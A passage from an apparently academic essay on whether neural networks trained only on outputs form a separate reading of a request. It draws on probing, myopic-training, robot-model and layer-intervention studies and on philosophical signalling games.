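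With *p* = 0.3, ordinary training reached a normalised loss of 0.0030, and myopic training reached 1.03. Always answering zero would have scored 1.26. Probes confirmed that the ordinary network's states contained the sine of the current number before any output needed it. The result held even when the sines were seldom useful. With *p* = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use a given sine, yet the ordinary network still reached 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic one. Training on outputs can therefore produce a state that usually no output uses. This means the general pattern that premise 3 relies on can hold without holding for the single response that premise 4 needs.

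The gap between ordinary and myopic training was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (weights), on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that had to predict each token from the current one alone scored 5.33. In the usual units, these losses correspond to choosing among about 27, 30 and 206 equally likely tokens. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of access to past states, although its training never adjusted earlier states to help with later predictions.

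They also fine-tuned Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. They started from ordinary pretrained checkpoints because they did not have enough data to train the larger models from scratch. The myopic versions therefore began with whatever preparatory features the models had learned in ordinary training, so their gap is hard to compare with GPT-2's.

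A myopic state is still shaped by an output, because it has to support its own prediction of the next token. In a request, however, that token is usually another word of the request. Breadcrumbs are features that help predict the next token and also turn out to be useful for later ones. If they explain most of what later tokens use, then much of what an answer draws on could have formed without training passing errors in answers back to the request's states. That weakens the idea that those states exist for the sake of the response. It does not show that they represent what the user wants done, because a feature that helps predict the word "window" need not represent that. Wu and colleagues also measured the average loss on text, not whether a model did as it was asked.

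### Later tests

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a far larger gap, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones, so model size alone does not determine the gap. Some of the difference may come from the method, since Wu and colleagues let later errors train the weights with which a token reads earlier states, whereas Rofin and colleagues appear to block those gradients too. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model, so simple syntax does not seem to need pre-caching.

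Their study of the board game Othello is closer to the button example. The network is given only a list of moves, never the board, and learns to predict which moves are legal next. Many squares don't affect which moves are legal at a given moment, so different boards can allow the same moves, just as "open the door" and "open the window" call for the same button. Earlier research had found that such a network's record of the board is fragile, particularly for boards that allow the same next moves.

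Rofin and colleagues found that probes recovered the irrelevant squares better than chance, but less well than the relevant ones. They then divided the gradient into three parts that sum exactly to the whole. These parts come from the immediate prediction, pre-caching, and *circuit sharing*. Circuit sharing occurs because the network uses the same weights everywhere, so a feature learned where it is useful also appears elsewhere. For irrelevant squares, the immediate prediction had an effect indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74). Pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) both strengthened the record of these squares.

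The Othello network, trained only on outputs, kept distinctions that its current output ignored, though less reliably. However, a square that is irrelevant now may matter three moves later, whereas the button network's output never depends on the window. The Othello result shows that information survives when a later output will depend on it, but it is weaker evidence about information that no output ever uses.

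Retraining a large model was impractical for Rofin and colleagues, so they examined Google's already trained Gemma 2 2B. They removed individual features and recorded whether the immediate prediction or later ones changed more. Features that mostly affected later predictions tended to be less useful to a probe for predicting future tokens. They take this negative correlation as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is compatible with the growing myopia gap in Pythia, because the two experiments measure different things. A feature can be necessary for a later computation without indicating which word that computation will produce.

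The information in a network's states also depends on the task it was trained on. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the states of models trained on an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while those of models trained to find paths carried information about tokens much further ahead.

### Foreseeing an answer from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested how much of a whole answer can be foreseen from a model's hidden states when it has read the prompt and written nothing. They recorded those states, let the model answer, and trained small probes to predict six features of the answer:

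- its length
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The experiments used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the base version of each, which was pretrained but not trained as an assistant. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the actual ones for the chat models, and less strongly for the base models. On the other four features, the probes clearly beat random guessing for both kinds of model. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though usually less well. In tests of models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models within a family gave more predictable answers.

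The models themselves were poor at the same task. When Dong and colleagues prompted them to estimate an answer's length before writing it, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real length, and most chat models did only slightly better. The states contained information about length that was missing from the models' estimates.

A state from which a probe can predict a model's answer need not be a plan, although Dong and colleagues describe it as response planning. In their experiments the model always chose the most probable next token, so any complete record of the prompt, including its text, determined the entire answer. Someone who has never used the model could guess that "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" will get a longer reply than "What is the capital of France?" A probe that predicts whether the model will answer correctly may likewise be detecting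 that a question is hard.

Small probes reduce this problem because they cannot compute the answer themselves, but they can still detect the request's topic or difficulty. Random guessing is also a weak baseline. Training the same probe on a different model's states for the same prompts would be more informative. If that probe predicted the original model's answers equally well, the original states would probably reflect the request rather than a decision about how to answer it.

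This limits what either side can conclude from the result. If the model responded to requests in a regular way, a probe would predict the response just as well from a state that represented only the request. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that this state is already the beginning of the response, as a supporter of the dissolution argument might say.

Other researchers define planning more strictly. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require an internal state to cause a particular later word and also shape the words leading up to it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" has a feature for that word that causes it to write "an" first instead of "a". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar definition. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that this ability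 increased with size. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Dong and colleagues do not claim to have met such a standard, and they leave open whether the states they probed influence the answer.

### Keeping a robot's errors out of its language model

In a chat model, the request and the response are both text, which makes their effects on training hard to separate. They are easier to distinguish in a *vision-language-action model*, which controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build such a model by adding a smaller network that generates the movements (the action expert) to a model pretrained on images and text (the backbone). They can then choose whether errors in movement change the backbone during training.

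*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, found that letting the action expert's errors change the backbone can harm the robot's ability to follow instructions. In one example, the company's earlier model π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of rubbish instead. This may be because a new action expert starts with random weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of its loss with respect to the backbone's states, ∂*L*/∂*h*, depends on those weights, so it initially points in a more or less arbitrary direction. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a robot model for scientific laboratories, reports a similar problem when errors in movement reach the backbone.

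Driess and colleagues fixed this by inserting a stop-gradient between the two parts. *FineART* (2026) defines a stop-gradient as an operation that passes a value on unchanged when the network runs but treats it as a constant when training computes gradients. In the one-weight example, the network would still multiply *h* by 3 to get its answer, but an error in the answer would no longer change *w*. The action expert can therefore use everything in the backbone without altering it.

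The model with the stop-gradient followed instructions better than an otherwise identical model on a task that involved putting household items in a drawer. Models without the stop-gradient could also follow language well in other tests if they continued to train on general images and text. Driess and colleagues say that their robots still sometimes ignore instructions even with the stop-gradient, probably because of correlations in the training data.

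The insulated backbone also trains on the robot's movements, so it is not a comprehension stage free of influence from responses. Driess and colleagues convert the movements into discrete tokens and train the backbone to predict them, along with general images and text. They say that the stop-gradient makes sense only with this additional training. When they froze the backbone entirely, so that no errors in movement could reach it by any route, the robot's performance was 0%. The backbone's existing states were useful for describing pictures but evidently did not contain what the action expert needed, at least in a form it could use. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) points out that the experiments did not test the stop-gradient without the action tokens, so they cannot show how much the stop-gradient achieves alone.

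*A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making* (Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) describes a design with a cleaner separation. In its simulated search-and-rescue system, a language model reads reports from people on the scene and sorts what they mention into categories such as hazard, safe zone and victim, each with a location. Software converts the result into numbers that can, for example, mark actions to rule out. The program that controls the robot receives only these numbers, not the words, and its errors are not used to train the language model.

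An engineer can check for misreadings before the robot moves, as with Misra and colleagues' marked goal. For example, the engineer can check whether the system recorded the bank or the bakery after a speaker corrected himself. On such messy reports, the language model was 91% to 100% accurate, while simple pattern matching fell to between 20% and 36%. Panagopoulos and colleagues claim that the arrangement is sufficient in their setting, but they don't claim that it outperforms systems that train language and control together.

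Their system also discards parts of what people say, but for a different reason. The button network may drop the door because its response does not depend on the door. In their system, the designers' list of categories determines what the robot receives. Anything in a report that fits none of those categories never reaches the robot, even if the language model represented it well.

### When the scene already gives the answer

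A robot model can keep an instruction and still make little use of it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They altered the instructions for 10,000 moments sampled from recorded demonstrations of ten household tasks. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that were not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. To find which layers the wording mattered in, they ran the action expert on an altered instruction, restored one layer's activity from the run with the original instruction, and measured how much this changed the error in the predicted movement.

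Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but only weakly when the instruction named an object that was not there. For GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for one that was present. The results for π0.5 are less certain because Wulff and Cangelosi mainly used a fast approximation. It agreed closely with the exact method for GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09), where the two methods gave opposite signs for the effect of reversed directions.

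Training on outputs could easily produce this pattern. If a scene contains one mug and one obvious place to put it, the picture already determines the correct movement. The noun in the instruction adds no information, so the loss doesn't push the network to use it. If there are two plates, the word "left" adds one bit of information that isn't in the picture. Wulff and Cangelosi note that the simple layouts in their benchmark may let the models rely on the picture instead of the instruction, so the tests may understate how sensitive the models would be to instructions in other settings.

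A model may understand an instruction well even if it reacts weakly when the instruction names an absent object. A person told to put the trombone in the basket, who sees a mug and a basket but no trombone, might well assume the speaker meant the mug. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every predicted movement with the original demonstration, even when the new instruction asked for something else. They note that this comparison can show whether the words influence the movement, but not whether the model interprets them correctly.

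## States that describe and direct at once

The smallest two-button network has a single state for both "open" requests. We could describe that state equally well as a reading of the request or as an instruction to press left. Philosophers have studied states like this, mostly in animals, and some think both descriptions are correct.

### Two ways for a list to be wrong

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, distinguishes *descriptive* content, which concerns how things are, from *directive* content, which concerns what is to be done. She introduces the distinction with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which the same list of groceries could serve as a shopping list or as an inventory of what someone has bought. If butter is on the list but not in the bag, the shopper has made a mistake if it is a shopping list, but the list is wrong if it is an inventory.

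A request is directive, but an interpretation of it, such as "the user wants the door open," is descriptive because it is true or false of the user whether or not anyone opens the door. According to the dissolution argument, a network trained on outputs has no description of the request separate from the directive state that produces the response. Philosophers have studied directive states less than states about what the world is like, although neuroscientists regularly ascribe other kinds of content, such as that of motor commands (Ward, 2026).

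Millikan defines both descriptive and directive content through *proper functions*. A thing's proper function is, roughly, the effect that explains why things of its type keep being reproduced. Blinking has the function of keeping objects out of the eye, even if most blinks keep out nothing. A state is directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it to produce a certain result. A state describes the condition that must hold for its users to succeed in the way they were designed to. For example, my belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help me stay dry only if the umbrella is there.

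When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks. The call's function is to bring them to the food, so its directive content is something like "come here and eat". The call works as designed only if there is food, so it also has the descriptive content "there is food here". Millikan assumes that the call leads the chicks straight to action, without their forming a belief about food, combining it with a desire to eat, and inferring that they should go. She names such signals and states *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

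Millikan considers the call more primitive than a description or a directive, rather than a combination of the two. An animal must combine a pure description with a goal, or a pure directive with facts, before it can use either. This requires practical inference, which the chick doesn't need to respond to the call.

Her discussion of honeybees bears more directly on networks. A bee's dance indicates where there is nectar and sends other bees to it. There is evidence that a bee watching the dance first marks the place on an inner map. Millikan argues that if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect the nectar, the mark is also a pushmi-pullyu representation, even though it looks like an ordinary description. An extra stage between signal and action does not by itself make a state purely descriptive. A hidden state twenty layers below a network's output may likewise have only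 one use.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea also allows one state to have both kinds of content, but he starts from what explains a system's success at its tasks. Roughly, a state has directive content if it contributes to that success by bringing about some condition, and descriptive content if it contributes by corresponding to a condition that holds anyway, so that later processing suits the circumstances.

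### A lookout and a helmsman

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals could acquire meaning without a prior agreement. The simplest version has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. For example, a lookout sees rocks on the left (S1) or on the right (S2) and raises a red or a blue flag. The helmsman, who sees only the flag, steers right (A1) or left (A2). Both players get 1 if the ship misses the rocks and 0 if it doesn't.

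If the lookout raises the same flag whatever he sees, the ship will miss the rocks half of the time, however the helmsman responds. If he uses a different flag for each side, they score 1 when the helmsman responds in the matching way and 0 when he has the flags the wrong way round. There are two ways to score 1 every time, because red can go with either side. Lewis called these arrangements *signalling systems*. Each is an equilibrium, which means that neither player could do better by changing only his own strategy. This is one of them:

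| State | Signal | Act | As a description | As an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, rocks on the left | Red | A1, steer right | "The state is S1" | "Do A1" |
| S2, rocks on the right | Blue | A2, steer left | "The state is S2" | "Do A2" |

Players can arrive at such a system without understanding it. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes a learning model in which the sender has an urn of balls labelled with signals for each state, and the receiver has an urn of balls labelled with acts for each signal. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act on it. Both put their balls back. After a success, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from, which makes the same choice more likely next time.

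Once the players have settled on the system in the table, a red flag raises the probability of rocks on the left from ½ to 1, and does the same for the probability that the helmsman will steer right. It therefore carries one bit of information about the state and one bit about the act, so we cannot use the amount of information to decide whether the flag means "there are rocks on the left" or "steer right". In *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, Franke (2012) remarks that the meanings that evolve in these games seem to be hybrids of assertions and directives, and that Lewis had already noticed this.

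### Who works out what to do

Lewis proposed to distinguish indicative from imperative signals by asking which player has to deliberate, as Huttegger (2007) reports in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*. If the sender passes on what he sees and the receiver has to decide what to do, the signal is indicative, like "there are rocks on the left". If the sender decides what to do and the receiver acts without deliberating, the signal is imperative, like "steer right". If the players' behaviour fits both descriptions, the signal is neutral.

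Huttegger finds something similar in the California ground squirrel and suggests that its two alarm calls might differ in urgency, with one prompting other squirrels to hide at once and the second leaving them time to decide. The calls seem to distinguish predators in the air from predators on the ground, but squirrels sometimes give the "air" call for a ground predator that is already close, and the "ground" call for a bird that is still far away.

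He built this into a game in which each player also chooses whether to deliberate. In one state, the players succeed only if the sender deliberates and the receiver takes the right act without deliberating. In the other, the roles are reversed. Each player has 16 strategies, but only two pairs of strategies always succeed, and every simulated population evolved to use one of these pairs. Under either pair, one signal is imperative and the other indicative by Lewis's criterion.

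In a less strict version, the players got half the payoff if the act was right but the wrong player had deliberated. About 80% of populations still evolved to separate the two kinds of signal. In the rest, either the sender always deliberated or the receiver always did, so all the signals were of one kind.

Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that Huttegger's signals still carry perfect information about both the state and the act. According to Chen, Zollman thought an indicative should settle the state without settling the act, and an imperative should do the reverse. He got this result by adding a second receiver who has to do the opposite of the first.

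Suppose the lookout is in a rowing boat and signals to two rowers. If there are rocks on the left, the left rower has to pull while the right one rests, which turns the boat to the right. If there are rocks on the right, they have to swap. The lookout can show each rower a different flag. Two of the arrangements that always succeed are:

| | Rocks on the left | Rocks on the right | What red makes the rowers do | What red settles |
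|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicative | Red to both | Blue to both | Left pulls, right rests | The state |
| Imperative | Red to left, blue to right | Blue to left, red to right | Either rower pulls | The act |

In the first arrangement, red always means rocks on the left, but one rower pulls when he sees it and the other rests. Averaged over the two rowers, red carries one bit about the state and none about the act. In the second, the lookout works out what each rower should do, so a rower who sees red always pulls. But red goes up whichever side the rocks are on, so it carries one bit about the act and none about the state.

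In both arrangements, the left rower sees a red flag when there are rocks on the left, and he pulls. Whether the flag is a report or an order depends on what the other rower sees and does, not on anything about the left rower or the flag he sees.

Both models have critics. Chen reports that Franke finds it strange to define the distinction by deliberation, since linguists do not identify imperatives by checking whether anyone deliberated. Chen adds that neither model has a counterpart to the pair "The door is closed" and "Close the door", which concern the same state of affairs in different ways. In Zollman's game, the two kinds of signal never occur in the same equilibrium.

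In Chen's own game, each message has two parts. The sender sees two features of the situation, and the receiver sees a third, which only sometimes affects what he should do. In the tidiest equilibria, one part of the message reports a feature and the other indicates whether the receiver needs to consider the feature he sees. The message works like an order when he doesn't need to and like a report when he does.

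There are 24 equilibria in which the players always succeed, and only eight of them are tidy. In the other 16, the whole message still identifies both features, but some of its parts do not track any feature on their own. When simulated players reached one of the 24, it was a tidy one about a third of the time. Similarly, in the machine that stored the sum and difference of two numbers, neither cell contained the reading, but the pair did. Learning may therefore produce a distinction that is real but spread across several components.

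### From players to layers

We can apply the game to a network by dividing its stack of layers at some point. The layers below the division act as the sender, and those above as the receiver. The request corresponds to the state of the world, the hidden states to the signal, and the response to the act. Training adjusts both sets of layers together to reduce the same loss, much as the urns gain balls after a shared success.

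The two-button network resembles the first ship. Its state has one use, so the state is both a reading and an instruction. The dissolution argument is right that this network has no reading apart from its response. But in Millikan's view the state would have both kinds of content, so it would also be wrong to say that the network has only instructions.

If we add a lamp that is on half of the time and reverses the buttons, "open" requires the left button when the lamp is off and the right one when it is on. The network could succeed in two simple ways. Its earlier layers could record what the user wants, and its later layers could combine this with the lamp's state. Or the earlier layers could combine the request with the lamp's state immediately and pass on only which button to press.

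Let *Q* be whether the request is to open or to close, *A* the correct button, and *H* the state at the division between the layers. Writing *I*(*X*; *Y*) for the information that *X* carries about *Y*,

first solution: *I*(*H*; *Q*) = 1 bit, *I*(*H*; *A*) = 0 bits

second solution: *I*(*H*; *Q*) = 0 bits, *I*(*H*; *A*) = 1 bit

In the first solution, we can know that the user wants something opened without knowing which button is correct, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off. In the second, we can know that the left button is correct without knowing what the user wants. These are Zollman's two arrangements, with the lamp's setting in place of the choice of rower. Both solutions always produce the correct output, so the loss on outputs does not favour either.

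The theory therefore predicts that a state serving one fixed response will both describe the request and direct the response. A state gains descriptive content of its own if it keeps tracking the request while several receivers use it differently, or while a single receiver responds to it differently in different circumstances. But a task with several possible responses does not guarantee that such a state exists, because the network may work out the response earlier. A hidden state is also a long vector, so it could contain a separate instruction for each receiver, just as the lookout can show each rower his own flag.

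In a language model, the order of the text can prevent the network from reducing a request to a single action while reading it. A token's hidden state can usually depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the text mentions the lamp that determines which button to press only after the request, the hidden states of the request's tokens cannot depend on the lamp. The network cannot yet have reduced them to "press left", because they have to be able to lead to either button.

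A supporter of the dissolution argument could reply that these states contain a conditional instruction, "press left if the lamp is off and right if it is on". This reply is hard to refute when there are only one lamp and two buttons, because the instruction is appropriate for exactly the requests in which the user wants something opened. It becomes less attractive as the network uses the same reading of a request in more ways. Each use adds a clause to the instruction, and the clauses have little in common except what the user asked for.

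The analogy between players and layers is imperfect because layers have no interests that could conflict. Lewis's players share a payoff, as layers share a loss, but a helmsman could still have his own reasons to wreck the ship. When a chat model declines a request, training has shaped both its earlier and later layers to produce that response, so a later layer has not rebelled against an earlier one. The game can explain how a state might come to describe a request, but it doesn't explain disobedience.

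Lewis's criterion is also difficult to apply because it requires us to say which layers have discretion. Huttegger counts any mechanism that processes information and leads to an output as deliberation, even one in a single cell, and by that standard every layer deliberates. Zollman's criterion is easier to apply, but its result depends on where we divide the network. In the first solution to the lamp problem, the state is descriptive if we divide the network below the point where the lamp comes in, and an instruction if we divide it further up. Later layers also differ from the helmsman, who learns about the rocks only from the flag. They can often get information about a request from several tokens, so it doesn't all have to pass through one state.

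### One task state for acting and telling

In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) built networks that perform tasks from verbal instructions and can also put a task into words. The 50 tasks, each with 20 differently worded instructions, resemble laboratory tests of perception. For example, the network receives two stimuli in different directions and has to respond in the direction of the stronger one, or the weaker one, or not respond.

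A pretrained language model processes the instruction, and a trained linear map reduces the result to 64 numbers. A second network of 256 units receives these numbers and the stimuli, and produces the movement. In the game's terms, the language model and the linear map are the sender, and the second network is the receiver. The 64 numbers stay the same throughout a trial, and they don't determine the movement by themselves because the correct movement also depends on the stimuli.

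Riveland and Pouget trained networks on 45 of 50 tasks and tested them on their first attempts at the other five. The best networks that received instructions in words got 83% right on average. Networks that received an arbitrary code for each task instead got 39%, mostly by relying on what all the tasks have in common. Networks that received a hand-designed code for how the tasks were related got 88%. When the researchers gave the networks the instruction for a different task, the best instructed networks lost the most accuracy, which suggests that they were relying on the words.

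The choice of language model mattered more than its size. The best results came from a model of about 300 million parameters that had also been trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word, led to 68%.

To find out where the useful structure came from, the researchers trained a simple decoder to distinguish "choose the stronger" tasks from "choose the weaker" tasks for one type of stimulus and tested it on the other type. They made similar comparisons for other pairs of tasks. In the best language models, this transfer emerged gradually across the intermediate layers, before any training on movements. In the GPT-2 models, it appeared mainly in the linear map, which had been trained on movement errors. So even in systems with the same design, the sender's code can come largely from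 learning language or largely from learning to respond.

Some units in the second network looked more like instructions. One was active when the network should withhold its response, which was when the second stimulus was stronger in one task and when the first was stronger in another. The unit's preference changed to match the task, even for one the network had not trained on. Its activity tracked what the network should do and was not predictable from either the stimuli or the wording alone.

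Riveland and Pouget also trained a third network to turn the activity of the 256 units back into instructions. They then froze all the system's weights and gave it a task without instructions. The system used only feedback on its movements to adjust the 64 numbers until it performed the task well enough. The third network then produced a verbal description, which the researchers gave to a separate copy of the system with different weights.

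A partner trained on all the tasks got 93% right by following the descriptions, while partners that had not trained on the task in question got 78%. More than half of the descriptions were new wordings. With these alone, the scores were nearly as high, at 88% and 75% respectively, so the third network was not just repeating memorised sentences. Even when neither the system that described a task nor its partner had trained on it, the partner got 63% right.

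The researchers also copied the 64 numbers directly into the partner, which then got only 31% right, or 28% on tasks it had not trained on. Both systems had the same design and could do the same tasks, but each had learned its own code. The meaning of the numbers depends on the receivers that learned to use them, as the meaning of a signal does in Lewis's game.

By Zollman's standard, the activity of the 256 units has descriptive content because one receiver turns it into movement and another turns it into words. In the test without instructions, the system found the 64 numbers only by reducing errors in its movements, yet those numbers led to descriptions that another system could follow. This supports the earlier objection that a state's origin in an output does not determine its content. However, the third network had already learned its code from verbal instructions.

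It is less clear what the descriptions are about. Millikan suggests that human intentions are pushmi-pullyu representations, because a person can use the state that will guide her action as a description of her future, and plan around it. The third network's descriptions might similarly be about what the system is set to do rather than what it was asked to do. In the test without instructions, there was no request to describe. And because Riveland and Pouget trained the networks only to comply, the request and the intended response always matched.

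To separate the request from the movement, the researchers could train the system to choose the weaker stimulus whether the instruction was "weaker" or "stronger". If the third network could still decode which instruction the system had received from its activity, that activity would contain a record of the request that did not depend on the movement.

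## Locating understanding in layer depth

One reply to the dissolution argument is that training produces a comprehension stage that engineers didn't design. On this view, a language model's early and middle layers interpret the request, and its later layers choose the response. The model's reading of the request would be the network's state between these two steps.

### Thirty-one places to cut

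Write *f*₁ for what the first layer does to its input, *f*₂ for what the second layer does, and so on. A network with *n* layers computes

*f*(*x*) = *f*ₙ(… *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*)) …)

Now pick any layer *k* below the top. Let *g* stand for all the layers up to and including *k*, and *r* for the rest, so that

*f*(*x*) = *r*(*g*(*x*))

A layered network can be split after any layer but the last into a first stage that processes the input and a second stage that computes the output from the result. This split has the same form as Misra and colleagues' two-stage navigation agent. But any 32-layer network can be split this way in 31 places, including one that forecasts rain and never receives a request, so the existence of a split is not evidence of understanding. Locating understanding in depth requires a criterion for which split, if any, separates understanding a request from choosing a response.

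Suppose two machines with three layers each receive the word "fifteen" and deliver fifty blankets. In one machine, the first layer turns the word into the number 15, the second adds 35, and the last delivers the blankets. In the other, the first layer wrongly turns the word into 50, the second adds nothing, and the last delivers the blankets. Both machines hold the number 50 after the second layer, so looking there can't show us which one misread the order. Looking after the first layer can, but we know to look there only because we know what each layer does.

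Measuring the information in each layer does not show where understanding the request ends and choosing a response begins. The states at the lowest layer already contain the whole request, because they contain its words. Later layers can keep, lose or rearrange that information, but they can't add to it. And when the model always picks the most probable token, as in Dong and colleagues' experiments, the prompt determines the entire response before any layer runs.

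Layer depth affects how easily a simple probe can extract information from a network's states and what happens when those states are altered. A criterion based on alterations seems more useful, since a probe can find information that the network ignores. By that criterion, a boundary between layers separates understanding from response if changes below it alter how the model interprets the request, while changes above it alter only the response.

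### From fragments to words, and from words to predictions

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring layers in models that were small by today's standards (124 million to 6.9 billion parameters). The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. But deleting the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in one family of models. The middle layers tolerated either change.

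They proposed four stages based on this and other evidence. The first layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next group builds features that describe what the text means. Layers from about the middle of the stack onward turn these features into candidates for the next token. The last few layers remove features that no longer help and adjust the confidence of the prediction.

Some of the evidence came from the *logit lens*, which applies a model's output step to an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions hardly got closer to the final one in the first half of the model's layers, although earlier research had found that probes for features such as places and times improve a great deal in the same layers.

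This is roughly the order that the depth reply requires, with meaning before prediction, but the order is loose. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several stages can happen at once, and that they averaged over many tokens. If a model still works after two neighbouring layers are swapped, their order can't matter much. The models were also predicting the next token in random passages of text, most of which were presumably not requests.

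*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) examined the earliest stage in more detail by comparing how models process a common word as a single token and as two or more fragments. The twelve models tested assembled fragments into words mostly in the first 6% to 30% of their layers. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, this assembly centres on the second layer. Attention brings a signal from the earlier fragment to the last one, and the rest of the layer combines the two.

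The researchers tested this by copying activity between runs of Llama2-7B. The model combines "po" and "or" into "poor" fairly well, but does badly at combining "err" and "or" into "error". When they copied the second layer's attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the model's state moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed an average of 53% of the gap.

When a model fails to assemble a word from its tokens, the error looks a lot like a misreading. If "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts much the same continuations as for the whole word, such as "technology". If it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" or "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word. An engineer could trace that fault to the earliest layers. But understanding a request takes more than assembling its words, since a model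 can assemble "delete" correctly and still mistake which files the user means.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing the criterion based on alterations. They prompted three models (7 or 8 billion parameters) with phrases such as "Two months from January is" and edited the models' internal states in two ways. One edit steered the state at the starting month, for example from January towards February, which should change the answer from March to April. The other steered the state at the last token directly towards a different answer.

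Edits to the starting month had most of their effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and edits to the last token in the last third, with a sharp switch between them. The switch also appeared when the researchers edited the number of months, and in similar sums about weekdays and clock times.

Other results put a change nearer the middle. *FastKV* (2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the prompt tokens receiving the most attention keep changing from layer to layer until about layer 15, then stay largely the same. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports that a model trained on artificial data learned on its own to encode the deepest structure of its input in the middle layers and to use the second half of its layers to refine its prediction. The estimates differ partly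 because the experiments measured different things.

Haim and McNamee's experiment provides the best evidence of the group, but their task doesn't require a model to choose between responses. Someone who understands "two months from January" only has to work out that the answer is March and say so. The experiment shows the layer up to which the answer depends on the states at the question's words, and the layer from which an experimenter can change the answer directly. It doesn't show a point at which the model has understood the question and could still respond in different ways.

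### Answers that appear early

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) found candidate outputs from the first layer onwards. If the early layers only processed the request, they should contain little about the response. The study used a version of the logit lens with a learned correction that makes each layer's states fit the output step better. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early predictions.

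A lens always returns some token, even when the state has little to do with the output, and a common word is the best guess without information about the text. Gupta and colleagues checked whether the lens had simply learned to favour common words. They trained a second lens that learned from the most frequent token a thousand times less often, and it still returned that token very often in the early layers. So the guesses probably reflect what the early states contain, but they are too crude to count as responses to a request, and later layers replace most of them.

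Their results on multiple-choice questions are harder to reconcile with the depth reply. The models were given four worked examples and then had to choose a letter from A to D, or label a text as positive or negative. The valid answers rose to the top of the predictions in the first half of the layers, and which of them ranked highest changed during the second half. For Pythia-6.9B, the lens predictions favoured "positive" on average until the last layer, whatever the text.

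So the model begins to narrow down its possible outputs in the layers that were supposed to read the request. A supporter of the depth reply could say that this narrowing is reading, because only those four letters, or two words, would count as complying. That seems right, but then the same step helps both to interpret the request and to prepare the response, and a boundary drawn after it would count some of that preparation as reading.

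Harmful requests make a better test, because a model can understand one and decline it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two vectors in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B: a *harmfulness direction*, tied to judging a request harmful, and a *refusal direction*, tied to declining it. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged later, with the least similarity in about layers 20 to 28. This doesn't match a simple version of the depth reply, in which a harmfulness direction would appear in the early layers and a separate refusal direction in later ones.

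At layer 12, a single state may mean both "this is harmful" and "decline this", like the hen's food call. A defender of the depth reply could answer that layer 12 contains only the judgement of harm. Both directions come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so the apparent refusal direction there may be the same judgement. The similarity score is consistent with both interpretations. It also confounds depth with position, because the researchers measured the two directions at different tokens.

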